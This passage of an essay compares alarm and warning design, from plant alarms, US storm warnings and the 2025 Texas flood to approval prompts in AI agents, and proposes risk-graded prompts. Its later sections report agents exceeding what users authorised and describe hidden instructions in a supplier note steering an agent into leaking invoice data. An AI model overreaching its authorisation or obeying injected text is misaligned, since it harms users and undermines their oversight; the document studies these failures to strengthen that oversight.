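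If red means severe, the leak alarm is red and the filter alarm is green. If red means likely, the colours are reversed. Someone who does not know which rule applies cannot tell whether a red alarm signals a minor problem that is probably real or a severe one that is probably not.

Showing the leak alarm as unlikely to be true is accurate but dangerous. In the plant experiment, students responded to only one of 34 alerts that had an 18% chance of being true, and the leak alarm is true far less often. If staff responded in proportion to its reliability, they would check about one alarm in 1,000 and almost certainly miss the real leak. Showing the alarm as severe is also accurate, but staff would then see the strongest signal for 999 false alarms and might start to doubt other alarms that use it.

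Basing urgency on expected loss would account for both probability and severity, and would give the filter alarm and the leak alarm the same middling signal. Staff would correctly know that both deserve a check, but not what to do when they are too busy to check. Replacing the filter without checking costs $300, only slightly more than checking first, whereas shutting the plant for every leak alarm would cost $50,000 each time.

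The likelihood experiments could not reveal this problem, because participants lost the same number of points for a missed fault whatever the signal. The alarms differed only in likelihood, so that was the right thing to show. Where severity differs too, designers need two cues. For example, the sound could become more urgent with severity, while a word such as "possible" or "probable" gives the likelihood. The guidance for medical alarms is already close to this approach, because it puts severity ahead of reliability. For a hazard like the leak, an easy way to check the alarm would probably help more than either cue.

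### Do urgent false alarms do more damage to trust?

An urgent false alarm interrupts people more than a mild one and suggests a greater danger, so it might also damage trust more. Wiczorek and colleagues make a related argument about likelihood alarms. A message that there may be a fault is not proved wrong when there is no fault, so people may not count it as an error.

An earlier experiment at the same Berlin university is consistent with this. Sixty people used either an ordinary alarm or a likelihood alarm that gave the same total number of alerts, and those with the likelihood alarm trusted their alarm more. But its red alerts were right 88% of the time, compared with 43% for the ordinary alarm, so people had good reason to trust it more regardless of how mild its false alerts were.

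The 2004 experiment with spoken alarms tested this more directly by varying urgency and reliability separately. Students then reported how much they trusted the system, and they trusted the reliable one significantly more. The published abstract mentions no effect of urgency on trust. If urgent false alarms did much more damage than mild ones, urgency should have lowered trust in the unreliable system in particular. But with forty students and four sessions, the experiment could have missed a small effect, or one that takes months to develop, so it remains plausible but unproven that urgent false alarms do more damage.

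Lower trust does not always change what people do, since the pilots responded to both systems alike. It may matter more to people who have no procedure to follow. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded false alarms. One resident, Becker, leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test. She said that if the siren sounded outside a test, she would probably still feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. Her account suggests that an alarm can still feel urgent after people have stopped acting on it at once, though one person's account cannot show that a gentler siren would have kept her trust.

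## Severity levels in weather warnings

An evacuation siren like Carnation's signals only that people should leave. The US National Weather Service instead grades its warnings by how much damage it expects. It calls them impact-based warnings because they describe what a storm may do to people and buildings as well as its wind, hail or rain. According to Gelino and Reed (2020), the idea came after a tornado killed nearly 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 and two federal agencies concluded that better warnings would have saved lives. Five forecast offices began testing the format in 2012.

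### Three levels for each hazard

Forecasters add a tag for the expected damage, such as "considerable" or "catastrophic", to warnings at the two higher levels but not at the base level. The flood criteria below come from the National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office Water Resources Products Specification* (2021), and the thunderstorm and tornado criteria come from its *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023). The last column follows *Wireless Emergency Alerts & Impact-based Warnings*, a guide from the agency's office in Albany, New York.

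| Hazard | Level | Main criterion | Alert on mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorm | Base | Wind of 58 mph or hail of 1 inch | No |
| | Considerable | Wind of 70 mph or hail of 1.75 inches | No |
| | Destructive | Wind of 80 mph or hail of 2.75 inches | Yes |
| Flash flood | Base | Most flash floods | No |
| | Considerable | Unusually severe impact, urgent action needed | Yes |
| | Catastrophic | Water rising fast to levels rarely or never seen, with lives at risk | Yes |
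| Tornado | Base | Radar signs or reliable reports of a tornado | Yes |
| | Considerable | Strong evidence that a damaging tornado is under way | Yes |
| | Catastrophic | Confirmed tornado, with a severe threat to life and catastrophic damage | Yes |

Thunderstorm levels depend on wind speed and hail size, which people can measure afterwards. Flood and tornado levels depend more on the forecaster's judgement, so under the Albany guide, a team should decide whether to use the top level.

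The tornado levels also mix severity with certainty, because forecasters should choose "considerable" over "catastrophic" when they are less sure how widespread the damage will be. But a separate tag describes the evidence, either "radar indicated" for an unconfirmed hazard or "observed" for a confirmed one. Someone who reads the whole warning gets separate cues for severity and certainty, which the alarms for the gas leak and the clogged filter would also need.

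Phones receive flood warnings tagged "considerable" but not thunderstorm warnings with the same tag. They used to receive flood warnings more often. *Wireless Emergency Alerts for flash flooding reserved for most life-threatening events*, from the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, explains that limiting phone alerts to the top two levels would reduce their number. This is the same remedy as the stricter alarm in the chemical plant experiment, and it has the same drawback, because a flood that forecasters underestimate may not trigger a phone alert.

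The wording of a tornado warning changes more between the first two levels than between the last two. At the base level, flying debris "will be dangerous" to people without shelter. At the "considerable" level, debris "may be deadly", and the reader is "in a life-threatening situation". The catastrophic level uses the same impact statements as "considerable" and adds the headline "Tornado Emergency" with the names of the places in danger. An early version of the catastrophic text was harsher and warned people that they could be killed if they were not underground or in a tornado shelter.

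The advice at all three levels is to take cover now. That is sensible, because nobody should wait for a worse tornado before sheltering. But because the advice is the same, a higher level can help only by persuading people to shelter who otherwise wouldn't. Having higher levels might also lead people to treat a base-level warning as optional, much as the students in the plant experiment ignored most yellow alerts.

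Waiting for a tag before acting would be especially harmful because the tags have not been very accurate. *Verification and analysis of impact-based tornado warnings in the Central Region* (Obermeier and Anderson, 2015) compared early warnings with the tornadoes that followed. Most warnings were false alarms, whether tagged or not. Forecasters had also tagged only a small share of the tornadoes strong enough to need a tag, so a person who waited for one would not have acted on most of those tornadoes.

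### Does stronger wording change what people do?

Most researchers have tested the wording by asking people what they would do. In *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents of tornado-prone parts of the United States twice, each time giving them a randomly chosen message about the likely consequences of a tornado. On average, people were more likely to say they would protect themselves when the message described worse consequences.

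*Communicating Increased Risk* (Casteel, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants imagined that they managed an industrial plant. They read a tornado warning and decided at three points whether to shut the plant and have employees shelter. Those with an impact-based warning were more likely to do both, but only after reading the added text about the hazard, its source and its impact. This text seems to have persuaded them more than anything near the top of the warning. Participants' knowledge of tornadoes made little difference to their decisions about sheltering.

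Impact-based warnings are also longer than ordinary ones, and a longer warning might seem more serious whatever its content. *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings* (Casteel, 2017) describes a follow-up that added ordinary warnings of the same length, without the frightening language, to rule this out. It also used a more varied national sample. The 2016 experiments lacked this control and mainly compared impact-based warnings with ordinary ones, so they are poor evidence for what the top level adds to the middle one.

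A warning that makes people feel more threatened may not make them more likely to act. In *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, 1,364 New Zealanders read about an imaginary windstorm. Half read a warning about its impacts, and half read one based on wind speed. The impact-based warning gave people a stronger sense of threat but did not significantly change what they intended to do.

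*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* is more informative because it studied what people did in real weather. Participants randomly received either standard or impact-based warnings, and the impact-based warnings did not lead more people to change their behaviour. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event. The researchers suggest that fear of an imminent threat drives behaviour. If so, the time left before the event may matter more than the warning's wording, although a later warning also leaves people less time to act.

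These studies make it likely that describing consequences raises concern. They also give some evidence that it affects intentions, but the evidence that it affects behaviour is weak. Strong wording could also prompt unsafe actions, which a simple question about "taking action" would not distinguish from safe ones. For example, someone frightened by a tornado warning may decide to drive away, although a car gives little protection.

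A tag can also affect how many people receive a warning, even if they never read the tag. *Tornadoes Without Warning*, a study of a tornado that struck Knox County, Tennessee, included a survey of 287 residents. More of them had received the severe thunderstorm warning than the earlier tornado watch, which the study attributes to the "destructive" tag that sent the warning to phones. Another tag on the same warning, "tornado possible", seemed to have little influence on how likely people thought a tornado was.

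### The Texas Hill Country flood of July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose rapidly and flooded summer camps and riverside homes while people slept. The flooding killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The review gives this timeline for the area around Hunt, a small community on the river.

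| Time | Event | Phone alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch for eight counties | No |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning, tagged "considerable" | Yes |
| About 3:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Hunt | |
| 3:19 a.m. | Update to the warning, and a separate river flood warning | No |
| 3:35 a.m. | Warning extended, still "considerable" | Yes |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency, tagged "catastrophic" | Yes |
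| 5:10 a.m. | Last reading from the Hunt gauge, 37.52 feet | |
| 5:34 a.m. | Second emergency, from Hunt downstream past Kerrville | Yes |

The first phone alert came about 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt, well above the Weather Service's 65-minute goal. Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, had only 26 minutes.

The "considerable" tag carried less information here than the national criteria suggest. Because the area floods so often, the local forecast office had decided to tag every flash flood warning "considerable" or higher so that all of them would reach phones. Residents therefore had two warning levels instead of three. But the policy may also be why phones in Hunt received an alert at 1:14 a.m., when only one or two inches of rain had fallen and the evidence came from radar. A forecaster who reserved the tag for rare floods might have issued a base-level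 warning, which phones would not have received.

The phone messages barely changed as the flood grew. Between four and eight inches of rain had fallen by 3:35, but the alert sent then differed from the first only in its expiry time. At 4:03, "warning" became "emergency" and "dangerous" became "extremely dangerous". The instruction throughout was not to travel unless fleeing an area subject to flooding or under an evacuation order. The full bulletin at 4:03 included "SEEK HIGHER GROUND NOW!", but the phone message did not. Somebody in a cabin by the river who saw only the phone message had to work out that the exception for fleeing applied to them.

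Officials and journalists had access to more detail. The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026) quotes a message that forecasters posted at 3:02 a.m. on a chat service for their professional partners: "A very dangerous flash flood event is unfolding". The public update at 3:19 advised people to move to higher ground at once. It did not go to phones because, under National Weather Service rules, an update triggers a phone alert only if it raises the damage level.

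Forecasters had reasons for not raising the level sooner. There was no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the fork where the worst flooding began, and their calls to the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office between 3:38 and 3:43 failed. They declared the emergency at 4:03, based on radar and rain gauges. That was too late to help the earliest victims, however the warning was worded. According to The Kerr County Lead, the first person had died by 3:30, and several people had probably died at Camp Mystic, a girls' camp, by 4:00.

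Much less is known about how people read the alerts. Dub Thomas, the county's emergency coordinator, later testified that he had not sent an extra alert because the Weather Service's alerts "all provided a similar forecast" of isolated flooding and one to three inches of rain, possibly seven. His testimony is direct evidence that one official saw no clear increase in danger, but Thomas was at home ill that night and was not following the alerts as they escalated. The rainfall figures he gave also match the previous evening's forecast better than the warnings after 3 a.m.

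Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, may also have played a part. The 1:14 warning was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020, and three had come in the previous six weeks. None of the earlier eight was followed by a mass-casualty flood. Residents may have learned to expect little from a flash flood warning, but that history does not show what anyone thought that night. Some people were probably asleep, and others may have had no phone signal or have turned alerts off. The inspector general's review examined what the Weather Service did, not how the public responded.

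Local authorities could have added their own alert. One such message, which people usually have to sign up for, went out nearly four hours after the first flash flood warning, and it is unclear how many people received it, according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025). So there is no sound basis for attributing any number of deaths to the wording of the alerts.

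The river flooded again in July 2026. The gauge at Center Point, downstream of Kerrville, rose 32 feet in four hours, and forecasters declared flash flood emergencies before dawn, as FOX Weather's *2 dead as catastrophic flooding paralyzes communities* reported. Kerr County officials had no reports of anyone missing, according to Texas Public Radio's *Flood recovery underway as rivers remain swollen across South Central Texas* (2026). Almost everyone on the river remembered the previous year's flood, and that memory alone could have sent people uphill, so the outcome is not clear evidence that the emergency alerts worked.

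### The colour-coded terrorism scale

A level is even harder to interpret when the warning gives no place, time or instructions. The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five levels of terrorist threat: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

The national level started at yellow and never fell to the two lowest levels, blue and green, so the scale had three levels in practice and yellow came to describe an ordinary day. Officials raised the level to orange several times. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

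Officials had little incentive to lower the level, because anyone who moved it to blue shortly before an attack would have faced severe criticism, while leaving it at yellow carried almost no risk for them. The Texas forecasters also gave up their lowest level, but in return the higher tag got their warning delivered to phones.

The order that created the scale suggested protective measures for federal agencies at each level, but the colours did not correspond to set actions for the public. A family in Ohio that heard the level had risen to orange did not learn where an attack might happen or what to do differently. A task force reported in 2009 that people were at best indifferent to the system and at worst had lost confidence in it, and recommended cutting the five levels to three. In January 2011 Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, announced that the department would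 drop the colours altogether because they had given people little practical information.

The replacement, which began that April, was designed to issue alerts about particular threats, each with advice on what to do and an expiry date. Flash flood warnings already had a mapped area, a stated reason and an end time. Forecasters can also find out within hours whether a flood came, so they can learn how often their levels are wrong. Officials could not check the terrorism scale this way, because a quiet month at yellow could mean either that there had been no plot or that the precautions had worked.

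## Approval requests in AI agents as they are now

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, for example by editing files, sending e-mails or making payments. An approval request asks a person to allow or refuse one of these actions before it happens. The danger is something the agent itself is about to do, so the person can prevent it by refusing, whereas people warned of a flood can only get out of its way.

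### How an agent asks

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine that coding agents follow. The user sets a task, and the model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The agent's software checks the action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user for approval. The model receives the result and proposes its next action. A session may contain hundreds of these steps.

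The rules vary widely. The table shows how six coding agents treated files by default when they used their own file tools.

| Agent | Files in the project | Files elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Blocks |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Blocks |

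Agents can also access files through typed commands, and most of the six use separate rules to check only the text of these commands.

The approval request usually shows the command but not its effect. When Zhong and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex replace one word in a file, it asked them to approve a dense script containing several instructions. One of the options was to stop asking about that kind of edit. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the same character stands for that directory. The harmless command and the destructive one differ by a single backslash, so a request that shows only the command would look almost identical for both.

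Consumer products have a similar problem. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without offering any permission settings. The Claude chatbot sometimes drafted an e-mail without asking, even though they had set drafts to "Needs approval".

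*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent worked. It found no product that assessed the risk of each action to decide whether to ask. Users could tell from a request that some rule applied to the action, but often little about how much harm the action might do.

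### Prompts approved, plans rejected

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

The first figure could reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposed actions if 99% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking without reading.

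The same users do push back on plans, but plans appear less often than prompts, describe the work in ordinary language and come at a natural pause. Rejecting a plan may simply mean asking for a different approach, whereas people have little reason to refuse a routine command. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how much attention people pay to prompts and plans.

The number of people who turn the prompts off is better evidence that people find them a burden. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that automatically allow some commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

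### One dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

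Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

This decline looks like habituation and also fits the cry-wolf effect, because if one prompt in 50 is dangerous, the prompts are only 2% reliable as a warning. But repetition cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the command's position. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

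The experiment gives strong evidence that an ordinary-looking prompt is a poor safeguard under these conditions. It cannot show that the lack of an urgency cue was the cause, because no tester saw the same command with a red panel, a signal word or a different sound. It also does not distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it but did not understand it. Some may have understood it and approved it anyway, since nothing of their own was at risk in a test environment.

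### Anthropic's automated check

In the announcement, Anthropic used these results to justify asking people less often. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans ran by default in "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

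Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the number of harmless actions it stops matters too. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, most of them presumably harmless. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

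That account also acknowledged that auto mode might be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. The testers probably didn't review that carefully, and their 13.6% is what makes auto mode look so much better.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often can do more work. It also designed the check and the comparison. In real use, among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

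### Requests in plain language

Technical commands are hard to read, so people might do better with requests in everyday words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were part of its assigned tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

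Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved the overreach when the assistant asked.

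| Overreach | Every action | AI review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

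People who set their own rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with AI review. Only the difference between setting rules and deciding on every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because 114 of the 140 that people set were "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The approval rates in the last column are somewhat inflated because people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no requests about it. This inflation cannot explain the weaker protection overall, since the 40% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

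In the second design, participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, and seven of their ten requests were overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the first group. A request was therefore a better sign that something might be wrong. Yet participants approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40% in the first group. The difference may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that people became stricter when requests were fewer and more often justified.

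Approval also varied little with whether people could undo the action. In the first group, 12 of 34 people approved the $12 insurance, and 12 approved permanently deleting an old timesheet. The timesheet may have been worth nothing to its owner, so this is only weak evidence that the boxes failed to convey what was at stake.

The study involved no real money or messages, and 18 actions are too few to show much habituation. But participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a designer cannot judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

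### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

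Most users already try to match their attention to the hazard. About 77% said that they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. They also consider whether they could reverse the action. Users do this sorting themselves, so they have to spot the serious request among the routine ones. Time pressure makes that harder, and one interviewee admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

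Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference. A system that learned from these approvals could wrongly infer that a tired user trusts it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. These are self-reports, which probably make developers look more careful than they are. Most of the developers were very worried about unsafe commands and leaked secrets, but those who knew of security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because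 heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more requests. A cue that only makes developers more worried about agents in general is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Reviews of agent-written code

People can also become less strict over months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another person normally reviews before it is accepted. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Written comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The typical time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

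Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers had learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust.
- A growing backlog delayed reviews and eventually pushed people towards approval.
- Reviewers had become habituated and were inspecting the code less.

They favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back their comments most. But this pattern could arise without any loss of attention, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve, and better code needs fewer comments. The longer delay does not help decide between these explanations, because it includes the time a pull request spent waiting in a queue.

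Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Approval of agents' code rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, which is evidence against the idea that the agents simply improved for everyone. But reviewers may have learned with experience to give agents better instructions or more suitable tasks, which would have improved the code they saw. The study did not directly measure code quality. Counting the faults later found in approved code would help show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

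### Which failures a cue could address

An urgency cue is most likely to work on people who would refuse an action if they noticed what it was. Practitioners who skim requests, or who stop reading them after dozens of similar boxes, might pause at one that looks different. The possible gain is uncertain. A cue that only reversed the decline in Anthropic's experiment would raise the share of dangerous commands caught late in a session from 5% to 17%. To do better, it would have to get the attention of people who don't read requests even at the start. Researchers have begun to propose and test more informative requests, some with stronger warnings for irreversible actions.

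A cue cannot help people who never see the request. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of them users had let actions through automatically. These reports are not a random sample, so they do not show how common the problem is. But they suggest that harsher approval requests could backfire if they led more people to switch the requests off.

A cue also doesn't explain a command that the user does not understand. In 31 of the reports, the approval request had told the user too little. For example, a command to build a program can look routine while a malicious component hidden in the project copies the user's passwords. If the software that sets the urgency reads only the command, it will miss the danger too, and a calm-looking box may then reassure the user. Showing what will change lets users check it. Wu and colleagues found that developers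 who inspect the exact changes to code were less likely to approve several risky types of action, though these developers may just be more careful.

Some people see the request, understand it and agree. Nearly everyone in Yan's study let the assistant call the airport, probably because the call seemed helpful. The call was overreach only because nobody had asked for it, and the hazard was small. A cue that accurately matched the hazard would therefore mark the call as minor, and people would keep approving it. To draw attention to overreach, a request would have to state that the action goes beyond the task. Even that might not be enough, because participants in the group with their own rules approved 24 of 56 requests for things they had said beforehand the assistant should never do.

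## Adding urgency cues to agents' approval requests

An approval request could look more urgent, and take more effort to accept, when the requested action could do more harm. The designer has to decide how to rate each action's potential harm, how many levels to use and what the user sees at each level.

### A four-level design

Researchers who study agents already use several scales of harm. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts actions into four ascending tiers: reading; changes the user can reverse; changes that affect outsiders, money or privacy; and actions that destroy something or are hard to reverse. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the damage done by agents under attack on a seven-level scale. Both scales depend on reversibility and reach (who or what an action affects), but they weigh the two differently. The four-tier scale ranks permanently deleting a user's own file above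 e-mailing an outsider, while the seven-level scale ranks a harmful e-mail to an outsider above the deletion. The choice between them depends on whether the designer cares more about lost work or about harm to other people.

Neither scale includes the likelihood of harm. One way to combine all three is to set a starting level from reversibility and reach:

| | Small reach: a few of the user's own files | Medium reach: another person, money or private data | Large reach: many people, a live service or most of the user's data |
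|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard to undo | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The level then rises by one, up to a maximum of 4, if something suggests that the user did not want the action. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study also judged an action partly by whether it matched what they had asked for.

| Level | Heading and colour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The action runs and appears in a log |
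| 2 | Notice, blue | The action runs after 30 seconds unless the user cancels it |
| 3 | Warning, yellow | The action waits until the user allows it |
| 4 | Danger, red | The action waits until the user types the name of what it affects |

The design leaves out "Caution" because people confuse it with "Warning". ANSI defines these signal words in terms of injury, so an agent would use only their ranking.

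Three actions show how the levels work.

| | Read a project file | E-mail a client | Delete a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Nothing changes | No | No |
| Reach | Small | Medium | Large |
| Level | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| What the user sees | A line in the log: "Read budget.xlsx" | "Sends the March invoice to Ana at Northfield. You cannot unsend it." | "Permanently deletes the orders database and its backups. Two services still use it." |
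| What the user does | Nothing | Chooses "Send" or "Don't send" | Types "orders" |

The level depends on the details of the action as well as its type. If the agent attaches a file that the user never mentioned, the e-mail rises to level 4. Deleting the database falls to level 3 if a separate, tested backup exists, because the deletion is then easier to undo. Reading a file of passwords starts at level 2, because the file contains private data that the agent could pass on.

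A database deletion is already at the top urgency level, so the same red box would appear whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent chose it on its own. The request needs a separate line, such as "You did not ask for this", to distinguish the two cases.

### Matching effort to risk

Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's public guidelines for interface designers, also matches the effort of approving an action to its possible impact. For a routine action, the user chooses how long the permission lasts: this time, this chat or always. For a single consequential action, such as deploying new software, the user approves or rejects it. An irreversible action that affects one named thing also requires a typed confirmation. If it affects several things, a warning lists them.

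Under the guidelines, designers should also explain what the user can undo. In one example, the user has 24 hours to return to the old version of some software. In another, an agent requests approval to delete three databases that nobody has connected to for 30 days. The request includes a warning that the deletion is permanent and that services still point to two of the databases.

A typed confirmation makes it harder to approve something with a stray click. Some evidence from web browsers suggests that extra effort also changes decisions. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that extra steps in earlier browser warnings had increased the share of people who heeded them by 2 to 15%, depending on how complex each step was. But typing a confirmation can become a habit too. Someone who deletes ten test databases a day may soon copy each name without reading the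 rest of the request.

Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. The 30-second delay at level 2 comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes a three-tier scheme where medium-risk actions go ahead unless the user cancels them. Under Cloudscape's guidelines, an unanswered request should expire and nothing should run. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for a draft or a calendar entry, but not for an action the user cannot undo.

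Cloudscape's "always allow" option is harder to combine with risk levels, because it covers every future use of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who always allows a file search so that an agent can find prices in a sales folder. That permission also lets the agent search the user's whole home directory. The paper's software, ConLeash, instead offers permissions limited to, for example, one folder or one recipient. In a study of 16 people, these limited permissions were granted 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones were with an ordinary prompt. Limited permissions could reduce routine requests while still requiring approval for riskier uses of the same tool.

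### Showing consequences without a verdict

Colour and effort may make people pause, but people still need to understand what they are approving. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal.

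Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
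| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last version put the user's original instruction at the top and linked the relevant steps in one statement, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not include a judgment on whether this broke the instruction.

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first version to the last, and about 22 of those points came from adding information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were about 8 points lower with the last version than with the one before it, with a plausible range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with both the last version and the log.

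Hossain and colleagues worry that people would trust a confident but mistaken summary, so they link every statement to evidence the user can check. They also left out a verdict so that the last two versions would contain the same facts. The experiment therefore does not show that a verdict would have made decisions worse.

Risk levels and a neutral statement of consequences can work together. A red heading can show that a mistake would be serious, while the text lets the user judge whether the action is a mistake. The levels also help with the main drawback of fuller requests, their reading time. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours to read, while six would take just over three minutes.

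### The nearest tests of visual cues

No published experiment appears to have changed only the urgency of an agent's approval request. The closest evidence comes from browser warnings and from a tool that flags doubtful chatbot answers.

Felt and colleagues redesigned the warning that Google's Chrome browser shows when it cannot confirm that a connection to a website is private. They showed users of test versions of Chrome one of four warnings at random and recorded how often people stayed away from the site.

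| Text | Design | Stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

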